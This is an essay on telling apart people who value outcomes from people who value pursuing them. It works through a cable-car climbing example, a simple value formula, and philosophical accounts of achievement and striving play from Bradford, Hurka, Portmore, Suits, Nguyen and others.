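# Telling apart people who value outcomes from people who value pursuing them

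## Valuing an outcome, valuing its pursuit, and valuing both

Some people want the outcome of a goal, some want to work towards it, and many want both. Philosophers have drawn versions of this distinction since Aristotle, and psychologists and economists have their own. The distinction matters in practice because machines now supply many results that people once had to work for. This benefits people who wanted only the result, but it may take away the work that others cared about.

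Suppose two climbers go up the same mountain every summer. They take the same route, turn back in the same weather, and both say they go to reach the summit. Then a company builds a cable car to the top. One climber buys a season ticket and never climbs again, while the other keeps climbing. An observer who had watched them on the mountain for years might not have been able to predict which climber would do which, because until then the only way to reach the summit was to climb.

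An *outcome* here means the state of affairs a goal aims at, such as the climber's standing on the summit, described without saying who brought it about or how. *Pursuit* means a person's own activity directed at an outcome, whether or not it succeeds, so a climber who turns back in a storm an hour below the top has still pursued the summit. Something has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is valuable as a means to something else. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article *Aristotle's Ethics* describes the limiting case, in which Aristotle looked for a highest good that is desirable for itself and never for the sake of another good, with all other goods desirable for its sake. Most things people care about don't meet that standard. Health, for example, matters both for itself and for what it allows, and so can a climb.

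The two climbers differ, then, in whether the pursuit has final value for them. (Whether it deserves to is a separate matter, and one on which philosophers disagree.)

### What the value of pursuit is not

Valuing a pursuit is different from enjoying it, though the two are easily confused. Someone who climbs only for pleasure values the climb as a means to that pleasure, and an equally pleasant day's sailing would do just as well. People also value pursuits they don't much enjoy. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), the psychologists Schwartz and Wrzesniewski point out that most medical students don't find learning anatomy fun, and neither do most competitive athletes enjoy weight training. They think pleasure often accompanies such pursuits but doesn't have to. They also deny that a woman who enjoys gardening must be doing it as a means to pleasure. Whether someone enjoys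 a pursuit is therefore weak evidence of whether they value it for its own sake.

Side benefits cause more trouble in practice. Climbing makes people fit, teaches them to read weather and gives them company. These are also outcomes, though not the stated goal. A man who climbs to keep fit will refuse the cable car just as a man who loves climbing will, so the refusal alone does not distinguish them. One has to offer him fitness another way. If a rowing machine would satisfy him, the climb had only instrumental value for him.

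People may also want credit for having done something themselves. Someone who wants only the reputation would be satisfied by a forged summit photograph if nobody found out, but the forgery is worthless to someone who wants to have really climbed the mountain. Even wanting to have really climbed it differs from valuing the pursuit, because a genuine attempt that fails satisfies only someone who values the pursuit. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski make a similar distinction with an imagined schoolteacher who likes being admired. If she wants status of any kind, she might move to an occupation that offers more of it, or put her effort into self-promotion. If she wants recognition for teaching well, she is probably after the teaching, with the recognition as a by-product.

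### Making and doing, finishing and not finishing

Aristotle observes at the start of *The Nicomachean Ethics* that some goals are activities and others are products separate from the activities that produce them. When the product is separate, as health is from medicine and a ship is from shipbuilding, he holds that it is by nature more important than the activity. He later contrasts making, which "has an end other than itself", with doing, because good action is its own end. This contrast suggests that it matters who does a generous act in a way that it doesn't matter who builds a ship. The ship is just as good if someone else builds it, but if a neighbour gives money to a person in need, that person may well get the same help while the neighbour is the one who has been generous.

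In line with this contrast, he adds that in a craft it is better to err on purpose than by accident, while in practical wisdom it is worse. A potter who deliberately spoils a pot still has the skill, but someone who deliberately acts badly shows a fault in what makes action good.

Aristotle's distinction is hard to apply to the climbers because it sorts kinds of activity, and both climbers are engaged in the same kind. The season-ticket holder climbed to produce a state of affairs, much as a shipbuilder does, while for the other climber the ascent was closer to good action. To tell them apart, we need a distinction that applies to a person's reasons.

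Aristotle's second distinction, which has had a more lasting influence, concerns completeness. In the *Metaphysics*, he uses verb tense to separate movements from what he calls actualities. A person who is seeing something has already seen it, so seeing is an actuality, complete at every instant. A person who is building a house has not yet built it, so building is a movement, incomplete for as long as it lasts.

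Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, revived the idea in his book *Midlife* (2017) with a pair of terms from linguistics. As Oxford University Press (2026) recounts, Howard Garey introduced "telic" and "atelic" in 1957 to describe French verbs, taking them from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. "Emily walked home" is telic, because it has an endpoint, and "Emily walked after dinner" is atelic. Michael Ridge (2022), reviewing *Midlife*, quotes Setiya's definitions: telic activities "aim at terminal states, at which they are finished and thus exhausted", and atelic activities have no such state to aim at. If Emily stops halfway, she has not walked home, but she has certainly walked. (Aristotle listed walking among the incomplete movements, presumably because he had in mind a walk from one place to another. Much depends on how one describes the activity.)

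Setiya worries about a life built from telic activities because finishing a project ends one's engagement with something good, and the better the work goes, the sooner that happens. His remedy is to find more of life's meaning in activities that, as he told MIT News in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, "don't have an endpoint built in", such as reading, walking, or spending time with friends.

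Setiya's terms "telic" and "atelic" describe whether an activity has an end point, and they leave open whether a person values the outcome or the pursuit. Ridge notes in his review that telic activities usually have atelic counterparts. Writing a philosophy book comes to an end and thinking about philosophy does not, though someone at a desk may be doing both at once. He also argues that people can value pursuing a goal that has a definite end. Chess stops at checkmate, and a player may care about checkmate only because trying for it makes the game possible (the attitude that C. Thi Nguyen calls striving play). Conversely, a man who strolls after dinner only because his doctor told him to is doing something atelic for an instrumental reason.

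Setiya doesn't think anyone can really opt out of projects either. In an interview for Philosophy Break's *New Year's Resolutions*, he agrees with the novelist Robert Pirsig, for whom life grows on the sides of a mountain but "It's the top that defines the sides". People can vary how much value they also see in the process. The climber who ignores the cable car still needs a summit to aim at, because without one there would be no ascent to care about.

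### Is "having climbed it" just another outcome?

A sceptic can object that the contrast is merely verbal. The second climber also wants a state of affairs, namely to have climbed the mountain. So both climbers value outcomes, and the second climber's outcome just takes longer to describe.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of outcome. A *culmination outcome* is the end state apart from how it came about. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process, particularly who chose what. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host steered him into the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to grab it himself. The culmination outcome is the same in both cases, since he ends up in that chair. His preferences look inconsistent if we record only culmination outcomes, but consistent if we record comprehensive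 ones. "Outcome" as defined above means Sen's culmination outcome.

In Sen's terms, the sceptic is right that the second climber has a preference about outcomes, provided that these are comprehensive outcomes, which include how a result came about. The distinction still holds, because some descriptions of these outcomes mention the person's own activity and others do not. Something else can replace that activity only when the description leaves it out. A cable car can put her on the summit, but no machine can make it true that she climbed there.

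The redescription "having climbed it" also fits some climbers badly. It requires success, so it leaves out anyone who thinks a failed attempt was worth making. Changing it to "having tried" would include them, but with enough such changes the description becomes a record of the pursuit. A person who cared only about having climbed the mountain should be as content to learn that she climbed it years ago and forgot as to set out tomorrow. Some people may feel that way, but those who would much rather set out tomorrow value the climbing, and the fact of having climbed matters to them because of it.

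### An objection to "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Psychologists usually discuss this subject in terms of intrinsic motivation, which is doing an activity as its own end, and extrinsic motivation, which is doing it for some further result. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski think this distinction has been useful but is drawn in the wrong place. On the usual reading, a person with intrinsic motivation enjoys the activity and is indifferent to its result. Their counterexample is a serious gardener who cares a great deal about having a beautiful and bountiful garden but will not hire someone else to produce it. Her work is neither play nor merely a means to the garden.

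One proposal draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's notion of a *practice*, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and goods that people can get only by taking part. Bridge is a practice, unlike rock-paper-scissors. The value of a result in a practice depends on how it is achieved, so a keen player wants to win but gains nothing by cheating. The proposal therefore replaces "intrinsic" with *internal*, for motives whose results are closely connected to the activity, and "extrinsic" with *instrumental*, for motives whose results could just as well have come from something else. An instrumentally motivated person takes whatever route is easiest, while an internally motivated person cares about the activity, the result and the relation between them.

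They treat how closely an outcome is tied to a particular activity as a continuum. A teacher could earn a salary in many jobs, but her pupils' learning could come only from teaching. Praise from parents lies somewhere between. Even holidays are hard to place if she spends them preparing better lessons.

The gardener is an illustration rather than a finding, and so is their remark that children in the classic drawing experiments would probably not have been pleased if someone had handed them a finished picture. But the gardener example does show that such a person is possible, and a scheme with only two categories cannot classify her.

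### Four climbers and two tests

A little algebra makes room for the gardener. Let *O* = 1 if a person stands on the summit and 0 if not. Let *P* = 1 if they did the climbing, whether or not they reached the top, and 0 if not. Suppose the value of a day to that person is

value = *a*·*O* + *b*·*P* + *c*·*O*·*P*

The number *a* is the worth of the outcome alone, *b* is the worth of the pursuit alone, and *c* is the extra worth of having both, in this case of reaching the top by climbing there. *O* records Sen's culmination outcome, and the pair (*O*, *P*) is a simple comprehensive outcome. The formula restricts little, because there are only four possible situations and, if staying at home counts as zero, we can choose *a*, *b* and *c* to fit any values for the other three.

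Suppose four people differ in (*a*, *b*, *c*). The sightseer, at (10, 0, 0), wants to be on the summit. The striver, at (0, 10, 0), wants to climb. The mixed climber, at (5, 5, 0), values each separately. The achiever, at (0, 0, 10), cares only about reaching the summit by climbing, and of the four most resembles the gardener. A successful climb is worth 10 to each of them, so nothing distinguishes them on an ordinary day.

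We can tell them apart by changing the mountain example in two ways. *Offering the result* means offering the person the outcome without the pursuit and seeing whether they accept. With the cable car, *O* = 1 and *P* = 0, so the value is *a*. *Blocking the result* means letting the person pursue the goal when they cannot reach the outcome and seeing whether they carry on. If the authorities close the last stretch below the summit, *O* = 0 and *P* = 1, so the value is *b*.

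| Climber | (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Successful climb | Cable car | Summit closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightseer | (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Striver | (0, 10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed climber | (5, 5, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Achiever | (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both tests are needed to tell the climbers apart. The cable car is worth nothing to either the striver or the achiever, so offering the result cannot separate them. Blocking the result by closing the summit cannot separate the achiever from the sightseer, since both are left with nothing. Together, the tests give a different pair of numbers for each climber. Subtracting *a* and *b* from the successful climb's value of 10 then gives *c*.

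An observer sees people's choices but not the values behind them. If climbing and riding have no drawbacks and the alternative is staying at home, the choices are enough to tell the four people apart. The sightseer rides but does not climb to the barrier, the striver does the opposite, the mixed climber does both and the achiever does neither. But suppose that the effort of a climb subtracts 6 from its value, while the ride takes no effort. The mixed climber now gets 10 − 6 = 4 from a successful climb and 5 from the cable car, so she rides. With the summit closed she would get 5 − 6 = −1 from climbing, so she stays at home. She behaves exactly like the sightseer in both tests, even though climbing made up half of what she valued in a successful climb. Someone who accepts a result without pursuing it may therefore still value the pursuit.

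Blocking the result also has a problem. If climbers do not know that the summit is closed, they will all set off, so setting off does not show what they value. If they do know, it is unclear whether anyone who walks up to the barrier is still pursuing the summit. A milder test lowers the chance of success without removing it. With a chance *p* of reaching the top, an attempt is worth *b* + *p*(*a* + *c*) on average. At one chance in ten, that comes to 1 for the sightseer, 1 for the achiever, 5.5 for the mixed climber and 10 for the striver. This is the same ordering as with a closed summit, but everyone can still try to reach the top.

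Side benefits remain a problem under either version. The man who climbs for fitness turns down the cable car and carries on to the barrier, and so looks like a striver. The tests measure how much of the value comes with the pursuit. Whether that value is final takes the further offer of a rowing machine. (What an observer could learn by watching each step of a climb, with no test at all, is a separate problem.)

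Real values are more complicated than the four rows of round numbers. Pursuit comes in degrees, since a climber can hire a guide, use bottled oxygen or ride halfway. The number *c* can be negative, as it is for Sen's guest, who likes the chair less if he had to grab it. Motives may also interfere with one another. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski report a study, run with colleagues, of 10,238 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, some of whom they followed for up to 14 years. Cadets who had come mainly to serve and lead were more likely to graduate and become officers, but that advantage was weaker among those who also had strong career motives. The study relies on motives that cadets reported near entry, so it cannot show that one motive eroded the other, but it is evidence against assuming that two reasons for doing something always add up.

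Values also change, sometimes because someone has tested them. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski describe the obvious test of whether a teacher works for money, which is to offer her a bonus for higher test scores. If scores rise, the bonus has had an effect, but the offer may have created the motive rather than revealed one she already had. Similarly, offering a climber a cable car could make her want simply to visit the summit, even if she had never thought of doing that before. Values can also change in the other direction. MacIntyre imagines an adult who gives a child sweets for playing chess well, until the child comes to care about the game. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski doubt this method because the sweets may prevent the child from ever coming to care about it.

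## Philosophical accounts of achievement

The achiever cares only about reaching the summit by climbing there. Philosophers who write about achievement take attitudes like hers seriously, and some of their theories imply that she is right. They use *achievement* to mean, roughly, a difficult success that the agent brought about competently. They disagree about what makes such a success worth having, and about how much of that value remains when an attempt fails.

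### Bradford on difficulty and competence

Much of the recent debate responds to Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of the book for a philosophy blog, Bradford asks first what an achievement is and then why it is valuable.

Bradford defines an achievement as a process that ends in a product, but adds further conditions because an acorn's growth into an oak also fits that description. The product can be valuable, as a cure for cancer would be, but it need not be. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement. The process must, however, be difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people, and someone who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter has achieved hardly anything. Her last requirement is competence, which rules out people who get their result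 while badly confused about what they are doing. Competence need not make success likely. The winner of a race against many very skilled runners probably had some luck, but still deserves the credit.

Bradford defines difficulty purely in terms of effort. Von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that Bradford can't simply add the effort up, because a long enough spell of slight effort would then count as more difficult than an hour of very intense effort. Bradford therefore counts only effort above a certain intensity. The amount needed to make something difficult also varies with the kind of activity, so a marathon must take more effort than a board game to count as difficult. She defines competence as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the product.

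Bradford explains the value of achievements through perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. Perfectionists since Aristotle have nearly always included reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Difficult activity exercises the will and competent activity exercises reason. She thinks combining the two in a single process adds further value.

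Bradford claims that the value every achievement has, which she calls its essential value, comes from the process. This explains how an achievement can be valuable when its product is not. In an example from her book, retold in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018), Smith and Jones write equally good novels, but Jones finds the writing agonising and loses his wife, his house and his dog along the way. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater. If an achievement were worth only as much as its product, the two would be equal, and climbing Everest would be a wasteful way to reach a summit that a helicopter can reach. She accepts that a good product makes an achievement more valuable overall.

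One objection is that this gives people a reason to throw out their washing machines. Bradford agrees that doing the laundry with a washboard would be an achievement, but replies that people nearly always have something better to do. She also points out that many people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better versions elsewhere. These people in effect turn down an offer of the result without the work, but the pleasure of baking or brewing might explain that just as well as the value of difficulty does.

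### Hurka on trivial goals

Thomas Hurka wrote the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006). He follows Bernard Suits in understanding games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. It doesn't matter in itself whether a ball is in a hole or a person is on a mountain top, so if playing golf well is good, its value must lie in the process. Hurka finds two sources of value there. One is the difficulty of the activity. The other is the attitude of a player who accepts the rules because they make the activity difficult, and who therefore loves something good for the feature that makes it good.

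Hurka explains difficulty mainly by complexity, and offers a deliberately artificial model of it. Suppose someone reaches a main goal through two intermediate goals, and each of those through two small ones. Each goal reached other than by luck earns one unit, plus one for every goal that served as a means to it. The four small goals earn 1 each, the two intermediate goals earn 3 each and the main goal earns 7, for a total of 17. Reaching seven unrelated goals would earn only 7. The total does not depend on what the main goal is.

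Bradford would object that complexity only tends to make things difficult. Von Kriegstein reports her counterexamples: talking in one's native language is complex but easy, and holding a heavy rock overhead is simple but hard. Hurka admits that his model does not cover brute strength, and is unsure why we admire weightlifters more than the winners of pie-eating contests.

Hurka doesn't think the goal is always irrelevant. If someone works all his life to preserve Venice and his efforts succeed, Hurka thinks the work itself was better than equally complex work towards something trivial. That is why he would honour Nelson Mandela above Tiger Woods.

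### Other capacities and other people's effort

Sukaina Hirji accepts much of Bradford's account but thinks it depends too heavily on the will. Her main example, adapted from Virginia Woolf, concerns William and Judith, equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and the freedom to write in London, and produces classics, while Judith is kept at housework, forced into marriage, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggled more, then on Bradford's account her achievement has more essential value than William's, and more than it would have had if her life had been easier and her poems better.

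Hirji finds this implausible, especially in a theory about developing human capacities. Judith's persistence was remarkable, but much of her effort went into getting to write at all, and she never became the poet she could have been. Hirji therefore keeps Bradford's process, product and competence, but replaces difficulty with the requirement that the activity "tests the limit of an agent's perfectionist capacity". Her provisional list of capacities includes theoretical and practical reason, creativity, physical ability and the will. On this account, Judith achieved more than William in exercising her will but less in poetry. Hirji accepts that her account often cannot rank two achievements overall.

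Von Kriegstein objects instead that if only a person's own effort counts, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour is for a child. Von Kriegstein's *On Being Difficult* (2019) proposes a new account of difficulty, which, according to Hirji, also includes whether an average adult would be likely to fail.

Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, doesn't count the agent's own effort. He measures an achievement by how much harder the average person engaged in the same sort of activity would have to work to match the result than they work to produce an average one. The account doesn't require an actual contest, since a philosopher's book can be hard to match even if nobody is trying to match it.

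This seems unfair to Django Reinhardt, who became one of the great jazz guitarists after an injury left him unable to use two fingers on the fretboard. Dunkle replies that Reinhardt's music was great by the same standard as anyone else's, and that judging it differently because of his hand would be condescending. Dunkle treats relearning the guitar as a separate achievement that shouldn't be compared directly with learning to play with four fingers. This answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, and Dunkle leaves a general method for choosing one to later work.

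### Does reaching a goal make a life go better?

An achievement might be admirable without benefiting the achiever. In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore (2007) focuses on the benefit to the achiever and divides it in much the same way as the formula used for the climbers. The outcome on its own contributes whatever it would have added to the person's welfare as a windfall (*a*). The pursuit on its own contributes whatever it would have added without success (*b*). People who hold what he calls the Achievement View think that reaching a goal can add something beyond both (*c*).

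One of his examples also shows that the formula needs a correction. A man starts a company to get rich, goes bankrupt, and then inherits millions from an uncle. He pursued wealth and now has it, so the formula gives him *c*, but he did not achieve it. Similarly, a climber who collapses below the summit and is flown to the top by a rescue helicopter has both climbed and stood on the summit. The achiever would not value that, so for her *c* should count only when climbing gets her to the summit.

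Simon Keller, whose view Portmore criticises, thinks that reaching a goal benefits a person even if the goal is irrational, and that the benefit increases with the productive effort they put in. Portmore agrees that investment matters, but denies that effort is the right measure of it. If Hemingway's complete works filled more volumes than Tolstoy's and so required more trips to the library, that would be no reason to read Hemingway. Nor is the extra work a reason to do simple sums on paper when a calculator is available.

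Portmore measures a person's investment in a goal by what they sacrifice for it. He imagines two Olympic athletes who train equally hard. Fred loves training and would do it with no chance of a medal, while Greg hates it and misses his family. Greg has more at stake, because if he fails he will have given up those years for nothing. Portmore says success *redeems* a sacrifice by giving it a point. But redeeming a sacrifice can at most make up for what the person gave up, so nobody has a reason to make sacrifices just to redeem them.

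### Four test cases

The table applies the six accounts to four cases. Where an author did not discuss a case, the entry gives what the account seems to imply.

| Account | Effortless masterpiece | Lucky success | Gruelling but pointless task | Noble failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford | No achievement for its maker | Counts if competent | Counts, but seldom worth doing | No achievement, though will and reason were at work |
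| Hurka | Counts if complex | Doubtful | Counts for little if repetitive | Keeps part of its value |
| Hirji | Counts if near the limit of an ability | Counts if competent | Counts as a feat of will | At most a feat of will |
| Dunkle | Counts if others would find it hard | Counts if others would find it hard | Self-imposed hardship adds nothing | Does not count |
| Keller | Adds little | Counts if the person's effort produced it | Adds a lot if it succeeds | Adds nothing |
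| Portmore | Redeems nothing, but may count in other ways | Redeems any sacrifice that led to it | At best makes up for its own cost | Leaves the sacrifice a loss |

The effortless masterpiece is the hardest case for Bradford. Dunkle describes a painter, Helga, who keeps to a pleasant daily routine and, with far less strain than usual, paints a picture that starts a new movement. On Bradford's account, painting it was not difficult for Helga, so it was not an achievement for her. One could say that her real achievement was becoming an artist who can work like that. Dunkle replies with Liam, who has had an identical career and works just as methodically, but whose latest project is much less successful. Surely Helga has achieved more than Liam. Bradford can add that Helga's picture is worth more, but it would be worth just as much if someone else had painted it, so its worth doesn't explain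 why it seemed to matter that Helga painted it.

The accounts divide differently over luck. In one of Dunkle's examples, a treasure-hunter follows a dowsing rod through a desert and stumbles on a treasure. If the treasure was hard to find, Dunkle calls this a valuable achievement, which seems to credit the man for work that other people would have had to do. Dunkle's better example is Jesuina, who searches expertly for a wreck in a stretch of ocean too big to cover in a lifetime, and finds it. Bradford can also count this as an achievement, since Jesuina was competent. Hurka has more trouble counting it, because he defines achievement as realising a goal with a justified belief that one would do so, and Jesuina had no good reason to expect success. Real cases are also hard to classify. Bradford lists the development of penicillin as an achievement that involved luck, while Portmore calls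 Fleming's initial discovery a windfall.

Dunkle's example of a pointless task is a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay. Bradford answers that pain usually makes people less competent, and that there is more to life than maximising effort. But if the writer does just as well in pain, her account implies that the pain made his essay a greater achievement. On Dunkle's account, the pain adds nothing unless most writers inject capsaicin too. Dunkle accepts this exception because the rules of baseball are also arbitrary obstacles, and hitting a double is still an achievement. Portmore separates tedium from challenge, and sees a point in climbing Everest without bottled oxygen or building a cabin without power tools, but not in doing sums by hand.

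Hirji describes a talented scientist who misses the cure for a rare disease because a jealous colleague contaminated her samples. On Bradford's account, she has no achievement because she has no product. Yet she may have used her will and reason as fully as a scientist who succeeded, and Bradford thinks using them is what makes achievements valuable. It seems to follow that she loses rather little by failing, apart from the value of the cure. Hirji thinks she loses more, because she never fully realised her ability as a scientist. In Hurka's model, someone who reaches every goal except the last loses 7 units and keeps 10. Portmore takes the bleakest view of failure. His Dr Smith neglects her family for decades to cure people of Alzheimer's, finds a cure, and collapses on her way to publish it. A stranger finds her and calls for help but destroys her notes, and she dies a few days later. She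 had made a great discovery, but she would not have made those sacrifices for one that cured nobody.

### Crisp's doubts

These accounts assume that achievement matters apart from enjoyment. Roger Crisp, a hedonist about welfare, thinks that only enjoyment is ultimately good for a person. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel. If a life on the machine lacks something, real accomplishment is an obvious candidate.

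Crisp suspects that we learned to value accomplishment from our ancestors. Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, quotes him asking whether this might be "a kind of collective bad faith". Hunters who brought home more food would have won a larger share and higher status, so people would have come to prize accomplishment whether or not it was good for them.

A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics offers further arguments in defence of hedonism, though it treats none as decisive. People mostly enjoy the things they cite against hedonism, and aiming at achievement may bring more enjoyment than aiming at enjoyment directly. Few would want a life of achievement without any enjoyment. Achievements also look insignificant from the perspective of eternity, and it is hard to say why it should matter who does something, rather than how well the history of the world goes. Finally,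 if blind causal processes produce everything we do, we may deserve no credit for it.

Fletcher gives the best reply to the evolutionary argument by pointing out that it works equally well against pleasure. Creatures that enjoyed eating and mating left more descendants, and so, plausibly, did those that valued enjoyment. Crisp therefore needs a reason to doubt the value of achievement but not the value of pleasure. The point about joyless lives is also weaker than it looks, since it shows only that enjoyment matters too. The argument about who does what is harder to answer, because an achievement is by definition something a particular person did.

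Even if Crisp is right, the achiever's wants are the same, and an observer can still find out what they are. But according to Crisp, when someone else supplies the result, she loses only the enjoyment she would have had, and something equally enjoyable would fully make up for it.

### Which climber is right?

The four profiles describe what people value, whereas these accounts concern what is worth valuing, so an account can imply that a climber is making a mistake. In Hurka's model, if the summit is the main goal, with two camps below it and two stages on the way to each camp, a successful climb is worth 17 and a climb that fails above both camps is worth 10. Hurka says that the same goal reached without complex means might be worth 1, so the cable car ride counts as 1 here. Then *a* = 1, *b* = 10 and *c* = 17 − 1 − 10 = 6. On these numbers, the striver is closest to the truth, and the achiever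 is wrong to think a failed attempt worthless.

Perhaps surprisingly, Bradford's theory of achievement supports the same conclusion. On this theory, the summit has no value, but the climb exercises the climber's will and reason whether or not it succeeds. Success adds some value because only a successful climb is an achievement. Neither account gives the sightseer much support in the case of mountains. With a cure for a disease, *a* would be very large, and none of these writers suggests refusing a cure in order to discover it oneself.

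Dunkle's account fits the achiever best. The value he describes requires success in a competitive performance. The failed attempt lacks success and the cable-car ride is hardly a competitive performance, so neither has that value. Hirji would agree with the achiever about some activities, such as poetry, because a poet realises her talent only by writing good poems. But a climber who wants to test her will can do that without reaching the summit.

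Portmore's view has the strangest consequence: considering redemption alone, Greg loses nothing if someone gives him the medal before he starts training. Suppose the medal is worth 10 to him and the training makes his life worse by 6, so that *b* = −6. Redemption can add at most 6, so training and winning is worth at most 10, which is what he would get if he were simply given the medal. If he is given it after ten years of training that did nothing to bring the gift about, he has the medal but those years were still for nothing.

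## Philosophical accounts of striving for its own sake

Theories of achievement start from success and address what the work behind it adds, whereas Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), was interested in people who take up a goal because of the work it will involve. His short definition of playing a game, on which Hurka draws, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) illustrates this definition with a marathon. Runners don't usually care about being at the particular spot where the finish line is, and we know this because they won't take a taxi there.

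Suits's full definition has three parts. The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs a player tries to bring about, described without mentioning how. In basketball, it is the ball going through the hoop. The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of doing that. The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of the goal and the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. Someone who only wanted the ball to go through the hoop could ignore the rules and use a ladder.

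The prelusory goal is the outcome, *O*, in the climbing example. A person with the lusory attitude gives the outcome alone little or no value, so *a* is close to zero. But Suits's definition doesn't specify whether she values trying (*b*) or succeeding by the permitted means (*c*), so it covers both the striver and the achiever, who both refuse the taxi.

Suits meant his definition to cover all games, but some storytelling games have no obstacles. Nguyen therefore treats it as an account of one kind of play, which can include mountain climbing and even academic research. The definition may also cover too much. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) reports John Tasioulas's objection that lawful war would count as a game, since its aim is to repel an attack and humanitarian rules make that harder. The taxi example suggests a reply. Most soldiers would be glad if the invaders went home by themselves,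 whereas a chess player whose opponent goes home is left without a game.

### Wanting to win and wanting the struggle

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play by what the player wants from a game. In *achievement play*, a person plays for the sake of winning, or for something that winning brings. In *striving play*, she takes on an interest in winning so that she can have the struggle. One person can do both; Nguyen, for example, might play poker for the money and for the fun of the contest.

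This division cuts across the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value:

| | For its own sake | For what it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement play | A player who just wants to win | A poker professional who wants the money |
| Striving play | A player who loves the struggle | A runner who enters marathons for her health |

A runner counts as a striving player even if she values running only as a means to something else, and so does a man who climbs to keep fit. All strivers can get what they want from an activity without winning. Nguyen (2021) points out in *The opacity of play* that a marathon can improve the health of someone who finishes last. Blocking the result therefore identifies strivers but doesn't show whether they value the activity for its own sake or as a means to something else.

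Achievement players are also a mixed group. If an opponent fails to turn up, a poker professional will happily take the money, and so has more in common with the sightseer than with the achiever. A player who wanted to beat somebody may feel cheated.

### Refused lessons and stupid games

Perhaps everyone who plays hard really wants to win, and people who say otherwise are consoling themselves. Nguyen has two arguments against this.

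He plays racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. Suppose they are equally good, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he wanted as many wins as possible, he should accept. He thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games lopsided and spoil them. He would still try to win every game, even though he had turned down a chance to win more often.

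The story is imaginary, so it shows only that such a choice makes sense. If a real person refused, we could conclude that she wasn't trying to maximise her wins. But she might have refused because she dislikes lessons, because she worries about her marriage (Nguyen admits that it would be unpleasant if either spouse always won), or because she wants to win, but only against an equal.

The problem with that last possibility can be illustrated with invented numbers. Lessons would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 90%. A striver gets 10 from a close match and 3 from a lopsided one, whoever wins, so she refuses. Someone who values every win at 10 accepts, because her average would rise from 5 to 9. But an achiever who cares about difficulty might value a win over an equal at 10 and an easy win at 2. Lessons would lower her average from 5 to 1.8, so she also refuses. She can be distinguished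 from the striver by the value she places on a narrow defeat, which is 0 for her and 10 for the striver.

Nguyen (2023) adds in *Games Unlike Life* that if he found a strategy guide to a favourite card game, he wouldn't read it secretly, but he would be glad for everyone at the table to read it, because the game would become richer. These preferences help rule out laziness, since a lazy player would leave the guide alone in both cases. They don't rule out an achievement player who wants hard-won victories. Accepting lessons doesn't show that someone is an achievement player either, because chess and go become more interesting as people get better at them.

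Nguyen's other argument is about what he calls *stupid games*, which are fun only if you try to win and most fun when you fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the best moment comes when they all collapse on top of one another. In Bag on Your Head, everyone wears a paper bag and tries to pull off other people's. The last person still wearing one has won, and stumbles around the room while the others try not to laugh. Nguyen thinks only a striving player can play these games properly.

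In the formula, a Twister player might have *b* = 10 and *c* = −6. Falling over is worth 10 to her and staying up is worth 4, but she has to try to stay up or the fall won't be funny. So a person can sincerely try to succeed even though she would enjoy failing more.

Someone who keeps suggesting Twister and laughs hardest when she herself falls probably doesn't play for the sake of winning. But she may play for the company, or she may want to win and take losing well. She may also enjoy other people's mishaps more than her own. Bag on Your Head is a doubtful example because the people laughing have already lost and are laughing at the winner. Nguyen needs only one genuine case to show that striving play exists, and Twister probably provides many. But we can infer little from Twister about how the same people approach chess, let alone their work.

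### Why strivers have to want to win

A friend of Nguyen's was losing at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son. The boy was enjoying himself so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, he offered him some cash so that he could ruin him again.

If strivers kept their real purpose in mind, they would behave like the boy. A chess player with no clock would avoid checkmate to prolong the game, and would pass up any move strong enough to make the rest easy. She would have to worry about winning too soon as well as losing. Nguyen thinks this would ruin the absorption she was after, so while she plays, winning has to feel like a final end. He compares this to relaxing, which people can't do while reminding themselves to relax.

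Nguyen calls goals of this kind *disposable ends*. On a board-game night, people who had no interest in green cardboard tokens before the game may worry about who has more of them, then sweep them into a plastic bag an hour later. Or a host might propose charades to get shy guests talking, then call it off if they start to bicker. Nguyen thinks the wish to win then fades without anyone having to weigh it against the wish for a pleasant evening.

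The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that no one can really want something just because wanting it is useful. He imagines a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, so that he can sell them more enthusiastically. After losing the job, the salesman can buy a car with a moonroof at a discount. Millgram thinks he won't bother, because he will remember why he acquired the desire. Millgram concludes that the desire was never real. Nguyen replies that the salesman needed only to have the desire, while a striver needs to act on hers, because there is no struggle unless she tries to win. This seems right while the game lasts, but afterwards the striver, like the salesman, no longer has a reason to act on the desire.

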